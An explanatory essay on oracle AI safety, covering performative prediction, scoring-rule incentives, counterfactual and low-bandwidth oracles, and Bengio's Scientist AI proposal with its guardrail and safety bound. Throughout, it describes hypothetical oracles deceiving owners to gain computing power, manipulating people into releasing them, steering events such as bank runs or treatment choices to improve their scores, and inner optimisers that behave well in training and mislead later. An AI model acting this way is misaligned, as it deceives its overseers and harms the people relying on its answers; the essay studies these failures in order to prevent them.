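An agent that judges every future moment by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal. A system whose only goal is a high score for its next answer has much less reason to protect its goal, because nothing that happens after the scoring affects that score. This is one argument for building an oracle instead of an AGI that acts in the world by itself.

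### The case for oracles

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future towards flawed goals. They wrote that preventing this in general had proved harder than people expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but could still be dangerous.

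An oracle is easier to supervise because it has few outputs. An AGI that runs a city's water supply can open valves, order parts and reassign staff, and someone has to watch all of these actions. An oracle that advises the water company only sends back text. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. If it recommends draining a reservoir, nothing happens until an engineer agrees, and she can ask for reasons, consult a colleague or ignore the advice.

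An oracle also doesn't need lasting aims. Running the network for years requires something like a standing goal, such as keeping the pressure steady, but explaining why the pressure fell last night doesn't. Engineers can treat each question as a separate job with its own score.

People could also confine the machine physically, for example by keeping it off the internet, but even perfect confinement would let its answers out.

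Armstrong (2013) later called oracles "not particularly safe", because users can still fall for traps and manipulation or come to depend on the machine. He still considered them strictly safer than general AIs. This seems right for any given machine, since an unrestricted AI can also talk, and so could do any harm an oracle does by talking. But people may follow an oracle's advice more readily if they believe oracles are safe, which would cancel some of the safety advantage.

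An oracle could still influence events in three main ways. It may try to make its answers more accurate by changing its circumstances, its plans may have effects that the reader doesn't notice, and its predictions may change how people behave.

### An oracle that wants to be accurate

Suppose an oracle gets one point for each correct answer, cares about its total over 1,000 questions, and is right 80% of the time. It could use its first answer to persuade its owners, falsely, that they need to triple its computing power. If the upgrade raises its accuracy to 90%, the oracle gives up at most one point and gains about 100 over the other 999 questions. It seeks computing power as a means to a higher score, even though nobody gave it that goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect.

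If the oracle cares only about its score for the present question, the upgrade comes too late to improve that score. But it might still be able to make the present question easier. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. If he announces a terrible jam there, all the drivers take Route B, where he can predict the traffic well. His forecast for Route B is correct, and nobody finds out that his forecast for Route A was false.

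An oracle that behaved like this would tend to make the world more predictable, which people might not like. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the worst case, in which the oracle could steer toward people's deaths because dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

### Plans that do more than the reader notices

A forecast is a number that people can later compare with what happened. A plan is harder to check because it may have hundreds of steps, each with its own effects. The person who asked for it will usually check only the effects she had in mind.

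Suppose a hospital asks an oracle to design its appointment software. The software reduces waiting times, but it also sends every patient's records back to the oracle and lets the oracle update the software without asking anyone. The manager who approved the design was focused on waiting times. The case for oracles requires a human to decide whether to act on each answer, and she did, but her approval protected the hospital only as far as she understood what she was approving.

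*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warns of this sort of danger, in which an oracle's answers might subtly change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. To steer events, the oracle in the hospital would need some aim beyond answering the question, such as being more accurate next time. But plans can also go wrong without such an aim. If engineers reward an oracle whenever reviewers like its plans, they will reward some plans only because the reviewers missed the drawbacks.

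### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a single number can affect events if people act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route across town. So many drivers follow the recommendation that the route becomes congested and is no longer the fastest. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

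Some performative predictions defeat themselves, like the one about the fastest route, or a forecast of rising Covid cases that leads a government to impose social distancing. Others fulfil themselves. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people did the same choice task five times. After each round they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to it. Someone who saw only the results might have thought the AI was getting better.

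This effect is fairly small, but it didn't require an AI trying to influence anyone. It could be much larger when one source reaches a whole population. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses firms that can use their predictions to steer populations towards whatever is most profitable for the firm.

### A bank run

If its predictions can affect events, an oracle rewarded for accuracy may gain by choosing which events to bring about. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simpler version, depositors stay calm if the published forecast is below 50%, and the chance of a run is 5%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 99%.

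The oracle therefore has two correct forecasts available. If it publishes 5%, the chance of a run is 5%, and if it publishes 99%, the chance is 99%.

Suppose the newspaper scores the oracle by the Brier loss, which is (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. A lower loss is better. If the true chance of a run is p, the expected loss is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

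The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If forecasts can't affect events, the oracle can only reduce the first term, and it does best by reporting p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. But this oracle can also reduce the second term:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | (f − p)² | p(1 − p) | Expected loss |
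|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.0361 | 0.0099 | 0.0460 |
| 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The oracle gets the best score by forecasting a 99% chance of the run. It doesn't have to lie, since that forecast is correct. Even a very inaccurate forecast of 80% would score slightly better than the correct and harmless 5%.

The logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper, has the same problem as the Brier loss. In this example, its expected loss is about 0.20 for the calm forecast and 0.06 for the forecast of a run. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the usual training objective for language models is equivalent to this rule.

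Neither rule favours disasters as such. If a calm forecast reduced the chance of a run to 0.5%, its expected Brier loss would be about 0.005, and the oracle would choose to keep everyone calm. It steers towards whichever outcome it can predict best, regardless of whether that outcome is good for depositors.

Sometimes the oracle does better with a false forecast than with the only correct one. Suppose that at another bank the chance of a run is 15% plus half of whatever probability the oracle announces. The only correct forecast is 30%, because 15% plus half of 30% is 30%. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the oracle instead announces 0%, the chance of a run falls to 15% and the expected loss is only 0.15.

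Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true forecast scores best when forecasts can't affect events) has cases like this one. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities. The situations were artificial, so this figure doesn't measure how inaccurate a real oracle's forecasts would be.

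### Where the incentive would come from

The bank example assumes an oracle that picks forecasts by the score it expects after people have read them. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such an oracle. If a model learns only from records of past events, its predictions can't change those events, so training doesn't directly reward it for steering.

Hudson describes four ways in which an oracle might end up steering events anyway. It might search through possible forecasts for the one that will score best. It might learn to pursue good scores from past data and then, once people use it, notice that influencing events can improve its scores. Its developers might train it with some method other than the usual step-by-step adjustment. Or some kind of competition might select for steering. For example, suppose two companies sell forecasts to newspapers in different towns, and one company's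 model happens to be more alarmist. Its forecasts lead to more bank runs in its town but also have a better record, so other newspapers switch to it.

Retraining on recent events has a different effect. Suppose the newspaper's model starts by forecasting a 20% chance of a run. The actual chance is then 5%, so the model learns to forecast 5%. If it starts at 70%, the actual chance is 99%, so it learns to forecast 99%. Perdomo and colleagues call these two forecasts performatively stable because further retraining doesn't change them. This kind of training doesn't favor runs for being easier to predict, and Oesterheld and colleagues think it could be safer for that reason. But the chance of a run still depends on the model's initial forecast.

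### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst about the oracle's abilities. In their model, at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release would give the oracle the highest possible reward. An intelligent oracle would choose that output. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that would still be safe under these assumptions.

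The counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. People ask a question, and the oracle chooses an answer.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automated judge waits for the real outcome and scores the answer.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

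The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is the real outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can't increase its reward by influencing readers, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads its answer.

Suppose the chance of a run at the newspaper's bank is also 5% when nobody sees a forecast. The oracle is now scored only on unseen forecasts. A forecast of 5% has an expected loss of 0.0475, as before. A forecast of 99% can no longer cause a run when it is scored, so its expected loss is 0.94² + 0.0475, or about 0.93. The oracle therefore reports 5%, and readers stay calm.

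One drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its prediction, but its readers do hear it. Suppose the bank is shakier and the chance of a run without any forecast is 20%. The oracle reports 20%, readers stay calm, and the chance falls to 5%, so the forecast is too high. If the chance without a forecast is 60%, publishing that number makes a run almost certain, even though the oracle had nothing to gain from one.

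Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, and made each public prediction raise the company's profit. A company that would have made 6 without a public forecast made 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The network would have had to predict 10.5 for its public forecast to be right. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

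This may be what people want from a warning. If a government asks how bad an epidemic will get, the most useful answer may be how bad it would get if nobody were warned.

The design also has to hide many answers, because the oracle learns only from the hidden ones. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 it can learn from. Each hidden answer must stay hidden, however urgent the question was. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

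The automated judge must also be able to find out what happened without asking the oracle's users, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate the judge. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. This seems hard to do for a long plan. If nobody reads the plan, it has no results to judge unless a machine carries it out, and then the oracle is no longer only answering questions.

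*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but the design would depend on the system actually using that model.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers people have approved in advance. In the extreme case, it can only say yes or no. It might still prefer an answer that would persuade someone to release it, but the list contains no such answer.

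Nobody knows how long an oracle's message can be before it becomes dangerous. Suppose the designers are confident that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, which allows 32 different answers, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. But if they can't check the first half without the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could also spread a dangerous message across its answers to several questions, so its goal must concern only its present answer.

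A short list also makes the oracle less useful. It can name the most promising research project from a list of 30, but it can't explain its choice or propose a project nobody has thought of. Someone also has to judge whether the choice was right. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out, so each recommendation would require funding two projects.

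Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one is scored after people have read its answer, so it can still raise its score with a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the question is which company's shares will rise most this week, the best answer may be the company whose shares investors will rush to buy once the oracle has named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend using it only for questions where the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

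### Changing the scoring rule

Other researchers have looked for a scoring rule under which an oracle would gain nothing by steering events, without hiding any of its answers. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that does this for yes-or-no questions in a model that includes audits.

Oesterheld and colleagues also have a partial solution for questions with two possible outcomes. If there is a limit on how sharply an event's probability can respond to the forecast, they can design a scoring rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as they like. But the rewards become extremely uneven. A human forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. The researchers prove that no rule can do the same for three or more outcomes. Even with two, if several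 forecasts would be correct, either the highest or the lowest scores best, so an accurate oracle would still have a reason to steer events.

Another approach is to ask what will happen under each possible response. A government could ask how many Covid cases there will be with social distancing and how many without it. If the forecast affects cases only by influencing whether the government chooses social distancing, it can't change the answer to either question.

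However, the oracle can now influence the decision. In a version of an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, treatment A cures 50% of patients, treatment B cures 25%, and doctors use whichever the oracle rates higher. If the oracle is honest, they use A, and its expected Brier loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it says that A cures only 20% but forecasts B correctly, they use B, and its expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The lie improves the oracle's score, and nobody discovers it because the doctors never use A.

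Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general, and they examine two ways around it. Under one, the oracle's reward depends on how well the patients do. The oracle then earns more if the doctors choose A, so it has no incentive to talk them out of it. But the doctors must first write down a utility function that covers everything they care about, which Hudson points out is hard. This reward also gives the oracle a stake in what happens to the patients, which is much of what people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

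The alternative is to subtract the unpredictable part of the loss, p(1 − p), and score the oracle only on (f − p)². In the bank example, forecasts of 5% and 99% would then both have a loss of zero. The oracle would neither gain nor lose by causing a run, so some other feature of the system would determine which forecast it gave.

The newspaper would also have to estimate p, and a single bank either has a run or doesn't. With n similar banks that have all had the same forecast, it could use

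(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

where p̂ is the share of those banks that had a run. On average this equals (f − p)², and two banks are enough for it to work in principle. It can't score a forecast about something that will happen only once.

Hudson's solution is to have two oracles compete. Each one's score is the other's loss minus its own, so whatever one gains the other loses. For each treatment, the doctors believe the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose both oracles say that A cures only 20%. The doctors use B, and both oracles score zero. Either could do better by telling the truth about A. The doctors would then use A, the honest oracle's expected loss would be 0.25 and the liar's 0.34, and the honest one would score 0.09. An oracle no longer gains by making the question easier, because it becomes equally easy for its rival.

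Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and oracles alike, only this kind of competition leads the oracles to be honest about the best action and the user to choose it. He infers that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. In his experiments, which had eight possible actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition learned to push the user towards predictable actions, and the user's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this and reduced steering that a model had already learned. But this was a toy setting, and the proofs assume that both oracles know the true probabilities.

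### Limiting answers and removing the incentive

Limiting an oracle's answers and removing its incentive to steer events are different safeguards, and an oracle can have one without the other. Suppose the newspaper allows its oracle to publish only "5%" or "99%". The oracle will still choose 99% if its score depends on what happens after publication. A counterfactual oracle with no limit on its answers has no reason to cause a run for the sake of its score, but if training has left it with some other aim, it can write whatever would serve that aim.

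Restricting an oracle to a list of approved answers works whatever its goals are, provided that nothing on the list is dangerous. A scoring rule allows much richer answers, but it works only if the trained system aims for a high score and has no other goals that its answers could affect. Engineers could use both, but the oracle would then say little, and they would sometimes have to hide its answers. Even then, depositors might panic at an honest forecast, and the owners might have commercial reasons to let the system act on its own answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* focuses on using training to remove the incentive to steer events from a proposed system called Scientist AI.

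## The formal argument for a predictor without goals

Scoring rules and hidden answers are ways to manage an oracle that may already have the goal of getting a high score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead proposes a way of training the oracle that is intended to make it very unlikely to develop any goals. The lead author is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018 and founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build the system.

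Bengio, Cohen and colleagues first proposed this system, which they called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Scientists could use it in their research, and it could check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents. The 2026 paper supplies the equations that the 2025 proposal deliberately omitted.

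Bengio thinks today's language models pick up unintended goals in two ways. They first learn to imitate text written by people, who want to survive and get their way. Then reinforcement learning rewards them for answers that people like, and so for having an effect on the world. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid both.

### Recording who said what

Suppose a shop claims on its website that a herbal tea cures colds. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that the shop made the claim on a certain date, which is true whether or not the tea works. The 2026 paper calls such a record a communication act. A plainer form, the factual syntax, is for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems. In doubtful cases, the system records a communication act, so even a claim in a scientific paper counts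 as something somebody said.

The factual syntax also expresses hypotheses. Whenever the system tries to explain why somebody claimed X, it has to consider "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation and give it a probability. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the tea works. The shop has a 90% chance of praising the tea if it works and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because the shop wants to sell it. After reading the website, the system should believe that the tea works with probability

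0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%

A successful clinical trial would be much better evidence. If a trial has an 80% chance of success when the tea works and a 5% chance when it doesn't, the probability rises to

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

People could then ask about the tea in the factual syntax and get the system's own estimate, and not what a shop would say.

But most questions people care about are in subjects such as politics and psychology, which have few verified facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that the verified facts mainly serve to teach the system the factual syntax, which it should then carry over to other subjects. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine this either working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that if it failed, the system would lack confidence and give probabilities far from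 0 and 1.

### What the predictor learns

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that someone should give a statement after taking all the data into account. The tea calculations are small examples. In general, the posterior probability of statement y in context x is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is the set of n training records and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any data. The prior would favour theories with short descriptions.

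Nobody can calculate this exactly for every statement in a language, so a neural network Q, the predictor, approximates it. Training reduces a loss J(Q), which is zero only if Q matches P_n on every question. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements. For example, if someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof, and Q would estimate the probability of each step.

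*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses "honest" in a narrow sense, to describe a predictor whose answers may be wrong but depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, and never on what the answers will bring about.

### Training that ignores consequences

The central rule is that training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause in the world.

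Suppose the newspaper that forecasts bank runs has trained ten versions of its model. It can choose the version that best fits a fixed set of past records, but it must not publish forecasts from all ten for a year and keep the most accurate, because that version might have done well by causing runs. The newspaper can still train the model to predict what would happen if it published a forecast of 99%, because the model can predict a consequence without being rewarded for that consequence. The newspaper can later add this year's events to its records, but only for a new training run.

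There is also a formal version. Suppose σ is a way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Then the loss must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

where σQ is the predictor that answers as Q would after the swap. Each training step must also treat the two alike. If training rewarded a predictor because its answers somehow led to more heads, it would treat Q and σQ differently and break the rule.

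This protection has gaps. In the paper's example, a number moves left or right along a line, partly in response to a predictor's forecasts. Swapping left and right turns 5 into −5, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't push the number towards 5 from both sides. But it could push the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The paper leaves open how many useful symmetries of this kind the real world has, and exactly how the formal rule relates to the informal one.

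The rule also applies only to the developer. If newspapers kept dropping forecasters with poor records, as in Hudson's example of competing companies, the newspapers would themselves be selecting for consequences.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

The scaffold around the predictor determines what to ask, when to search a database and which answers to release. It also contains any goals the system needs. For example, if forecasts of 5% and 99% would each be accurate if published, an explicit rule in the scaffold could select the less harmful one.

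The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before an answer is released, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm H with and without the release. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.2% with it. The log-odds rise by about 0.69, so the guardrail withholds the answer if α is 0.5 and releases it if α is 1.

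Small increases can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added, the log-odds would rise by 10. That would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million chance of harm into about 2%. The paper therefore sets a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole deployment. It doesn't work out how to choose α so that the total stays below A_safe.

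The same predictor answers questions from users and from the guardrail. If it had a harmful aim, it could give a user a dangerous answer and then report to the guardrail that the answer was safe. The main theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The bound

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answers anything. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

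probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper defines R_shell and C_bad by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. Developers start training from a network with random settings, and some such networks would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, at any step.

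Suppose C_bad is 1,000, and the bands look like this:

| Loss | Chance that training is now in this band | Dangerous fraction before training | Dangerous fraction now, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Medium | 30% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Low | 60% | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 million |

The medium band is the worst before training, so R_shell is one in a billion and the bound is one in a million. The actual chance of a dangerous predictor is at most the average of the last column, weighted by the chance of being in each band, which is about 0.6 in a million. The proof is essentially that an average can't exceed its largest entry.

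If training could instead multiply the dangerous fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1. The theorem would still be true, but it would rule nothing out, since no probability is greater than 1.

The paper acknowledges that the theorem is simple algebra once we assume a limit on C_bad, and that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The case for safety therefore depends on the reasons for thinking their product is small.

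The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the limit on C_bad. With unlimited computing power, Q approaches P_n, so the system becomes as safe as it would be with the exact posterior. This fits the claim by Bengio and colleagues that Scientist AI gets safer with more computing power, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception. But real training stops before Q reaches P_n, and the theorem is about the imperfect predictors it produces.

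### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used the game of Go to explain why dangerous predictors should be rare. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, a problem discussed below.) Suppose only one in 100 possible moves is good enough at each turn, and a player needs 100 good moves to beat a reasonable opponent. A player choosing at random would win with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. A predictor that manipulated people into giving it more power would also have to get many things right, so Bengio expects such predictors to be similarly rare.

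The 2026 paper gives a more concrete example, in which the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the chatbot can do serious harm only by gradually influencing 100 users over 100 risky messages each, and the guardrail must wrongly approve every message. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The paper stresses that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

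However, these numbers are so small because the mistakes are assumed to be independent, and a single flaw could cause all 10,000. If one predictor in 1,000 had learned that flattery is harmless and so approved every message, the dangerous fraction would be one in 1,000. Similarly, a good Go program finds its 100 moves because it has learned something general about the game, not through 100 separate strokes of luck.

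The paper replies that a general misunderstanding would conflict with much else that the predictor has learned. A predictor that rated flattery as harmless would also have to misjudge paraphrases of the same question or give inconsistent answers, and either would increase its loss. This would make such predictors rarer, but the argument doesn't establish how much rarer.

The comparison with random networks can also mislead. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do except by incredible luck. A random network could do little harm, but almost no random network predicts well. The theorem also requires dangerous predictors to be rare among the very few that do, which would be highly capable. The paper acknowledges that this is a stronger claim than saying they are rare among all random networks.

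### Errors that barely affect the loss

An appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses geometry to argue for this stronger claim. We can picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The predictor's loss determines roughly how long the arrow is, but the arrow could point in any direction. The predictor would be dangerous only if the arrow pointed largely towards the few questions that matter for the harm.

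Suppose there are a billion dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm, and every direction is equally likely. On average, one part in 100,000 of the arrow's squared length lies in those 10,000 dimensions. If a predictor is dangerous only when this share reaches 1%, then by the appendix's formula the dangerous fraction is below 10^−12,000,000. Almost any plausible amount of enrichment would leave that fraction negligible.

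In a real network, though, some directions may be much more common than others. By the paper's own account, the argument "can collapse" if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, where a predictor can change a lot without its loss rising much.

For example, suppose one in a million training questions is about flattery, and each wrong answer adds 5 to the loss on that question. A predictor that got all of them wrong would have an average loss only 0.000005 higher, so it could still be in the lowest band.

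The paper partly addresses this by requiring safety questions to make up a substantial share of the training. If flattery questions made up 1% of the training, the same mistakes would add 0.05 to the average loss, which would be much easier to detect. But this requirement covers every question whose answer could affect the chance of H, and developers might not know in advance which questions those are.

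### Whether training would find them anyway

The paper argues that consequence-invariant training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident, because it does not reward causing harm. Even if such predictors start out rare, that alone does not rule them out, since training regularly finds networks that would almost never arise at random. For example, it finds networks that play excellent Go, but it does so because the loss rewards good play.

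Such an accident is possible because training may reach some networks more easily than others with the same loss, perhaps because they are simpler. If a network that consistently ignored one type of danger were simpler than one that evaluated each case properly, training might favour it without any signal about harm.

The appendix combines these considerations in a more detailed bound. Within a given loss band, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most

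exp(K + K_init + ln N − S)

K measures how much training favours dangerous predictors by accident, K_init measures how much the random starting point favours them, N is the number of error patterns that could lead to the harm, and S measures how rare each pattern is. If S is 50 and the other three terms add up to 20, the bound is e^−30, or about one in ten trillion. If flat directions reduce S to 15, the bound is e^5, or about 148, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

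The paper argues that C_bad is likely to be small, but its appendix allows for a lot of accidental enrichment. According to the appendix, K should grow at most in proportion to the number of separate errors that must occur together. If there were 100 such errors and K were also 100, training could make dangerous predictors e^100, or about 10^43, times more common. The argument would then hold only if dangerous predictors were far rarer than one in 10^43 before training.

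The paper suggests testing parts of this by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence. If 3,000 randomly chosen predictors from a band were all safe, we could be 95% confident only that the dangerous fraction in that band was below about one in 1,000. Supporting a figure of one in a billion this way would take about three billion predictors, and researchers would have to be able to recognise a dangerous one. They could also check whether the signals that guide training, such as how steeply the loss changes, help identify dangerous predictors.

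### A goal inside the network

A network trained only to predict might still contain an inner optimiser, which is a process that pursues a goal of its own. Training selects a network for its answers and doesn't directly control how it produces them. A network could contain a planner that aims to gain more computing power and has learned that it is in training. The planner might predict accurately during training, because developers would discard an inaccurate network, and then mislead them once they rely on its predictions. The network's training loss could be almost as low as an honest predictor's.

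Yudkowsky's argument that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think makes this more plausible, since a network that answers hard questions well may need to plan well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* tries to keep most of this planning outside the network. The scaffold controls when to run a search or consult a database. If a learned component chooses these steps, developers should reward it only for making the predictor's answers closer to the posterior.

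The paper also gives several reasons to think that an inner optimiser would rarely succeed:

- If the loss reached exactly zero, the predictor would agree with P_n on every question. An inner optimiser could then have no effect on the answers.
- Above zero, the optimiser would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm. The theorem covers these errors whatever produces them.
- The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.
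- If the optimiser influenced an answer through the Explainer's statements, people could read them. If the statements didn't support the conclusion, the inconsistency would raise the loss.

The first of these is strong but describes a limit that real training won't reach. The lack of memory protects less than it seems to. Every copy of the network has the same settings, so all the copies could underestimate the danger whenever a question concerned, say, access to computing power, without remembering or communicating anything. The main defence is therefore that such a network would be rare and that training wouldn't favour it, which again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

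A related worry is that a predictor must understand dangerous agents to predict them. According to the paper, the posterior can include a detailed model of a criminal without having the criminal's aims. If the evidence suggested a hidden schemer was behind some events, an honest predictor would predict more harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

### What the model knows but doesn't reveal

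A predictor could also have information that its answers don't reveal. Suppose a model is trained on doctors' notes, and a patient's test results indicate a rare disease that her doctor has missed. The model may be able to recognise the disease internally. But when asked what is wrong with her, it may give the doctor's mistaken diagnosis, because that is what the doctor would write in the notes. The problem of getting a model to report such information is called eliciting latent knowledge.

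Scientist AI's approach is to ask questions in the factual syntax, which is supposed to mean "she has this disease" rather than "her doctor would say so". Bengio says this doesn't fully solve the problem. In his talk, he imagined a system that labels statements true, false or unknown. With enough data and computing power, he argued, people could trust its "true" and "false" labels, but it might label a statement "unknown" even if it had learned whether the statement was true. A guardrail would still work, because it can block any action that the system can't confirm is safe.

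The guardrail can query the predictor about statements such as "given the data, the probability that this plan will hurt someone is below 1%." That statement is either true or false, even if working it out takes a lot of computation, whereas "this plan will hurt someone" may have no definite answer yet because future harm is usually uncertain.

The 2026 paper defines a failure of caution as being much more confident than the posterior warrants, such as giving a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. It proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. However, the proof assumes most of what we would want it to establish, which is that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for almost all the questions people will ask. Even under that assumption, the predictor could still be overconfident about unusual questions.

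The words could also change meaning. Inside the network, "the patient is healthy" might come to represent "a doctor would write that the patient is healthy". The system would then give confident answers that were accurate about what a doctor would write rather than about the patient's health. Asked which part of his plan might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift and said he couldn't completely rule it out. His reply to Wiblin that a failure would show up as low confidence doesn't cover this case.

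Researchers could look for drift by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. The network might also have beliefs it can't put into words. The paper argues that its safety result doesn't require a complete solution, because hidden knowledge would cause serious harm only through the coordinated errors the theorem already covers.

### What the theorem leaves out

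The theorem covers only danger that arises inside a single predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves several other problems open:

- It states what the process for marking claims must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.
- It doesn't show that agents built on the predictor would be safe.
- It doesn't consider what happens when several predictors interact.
- It doesn't prevent people from misusing an honest predictor.
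- It excludes attacks in which someone selects the training data to make the posterior itself cause harm.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, which may be wrong. In 1960, for instance, nobody knew that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. An honest predictor with the data of that time might have rated them safe, and the guardrail would have approved a plan to produce more. The theorem wouldn't count this predictor as dangerous, because its estimates matched the posterior's. More computing power might help it deduce the risk from known chemistry, but otherwise it would need better data. The paper therefore has to assume separately that the posterior's estimates of the relevant hazards are accurate enough.

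### From a predictor to an agent

Another criticism, which Wiblin raised in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that the predictor may be too easy to turn into an agent. A short program could do it, like the one that keeps asking an oracle how to make the most paperclips. Bengio agreed that this would work, and he wants to build agents in roughly this way, with a guardrail.

But an agent that searches for effective actions may find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions. If an agent tries 5,000 of them, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%. A guardrail that is reliable enough for occasional questions might therefore fail to stop an agent that tries many actions.

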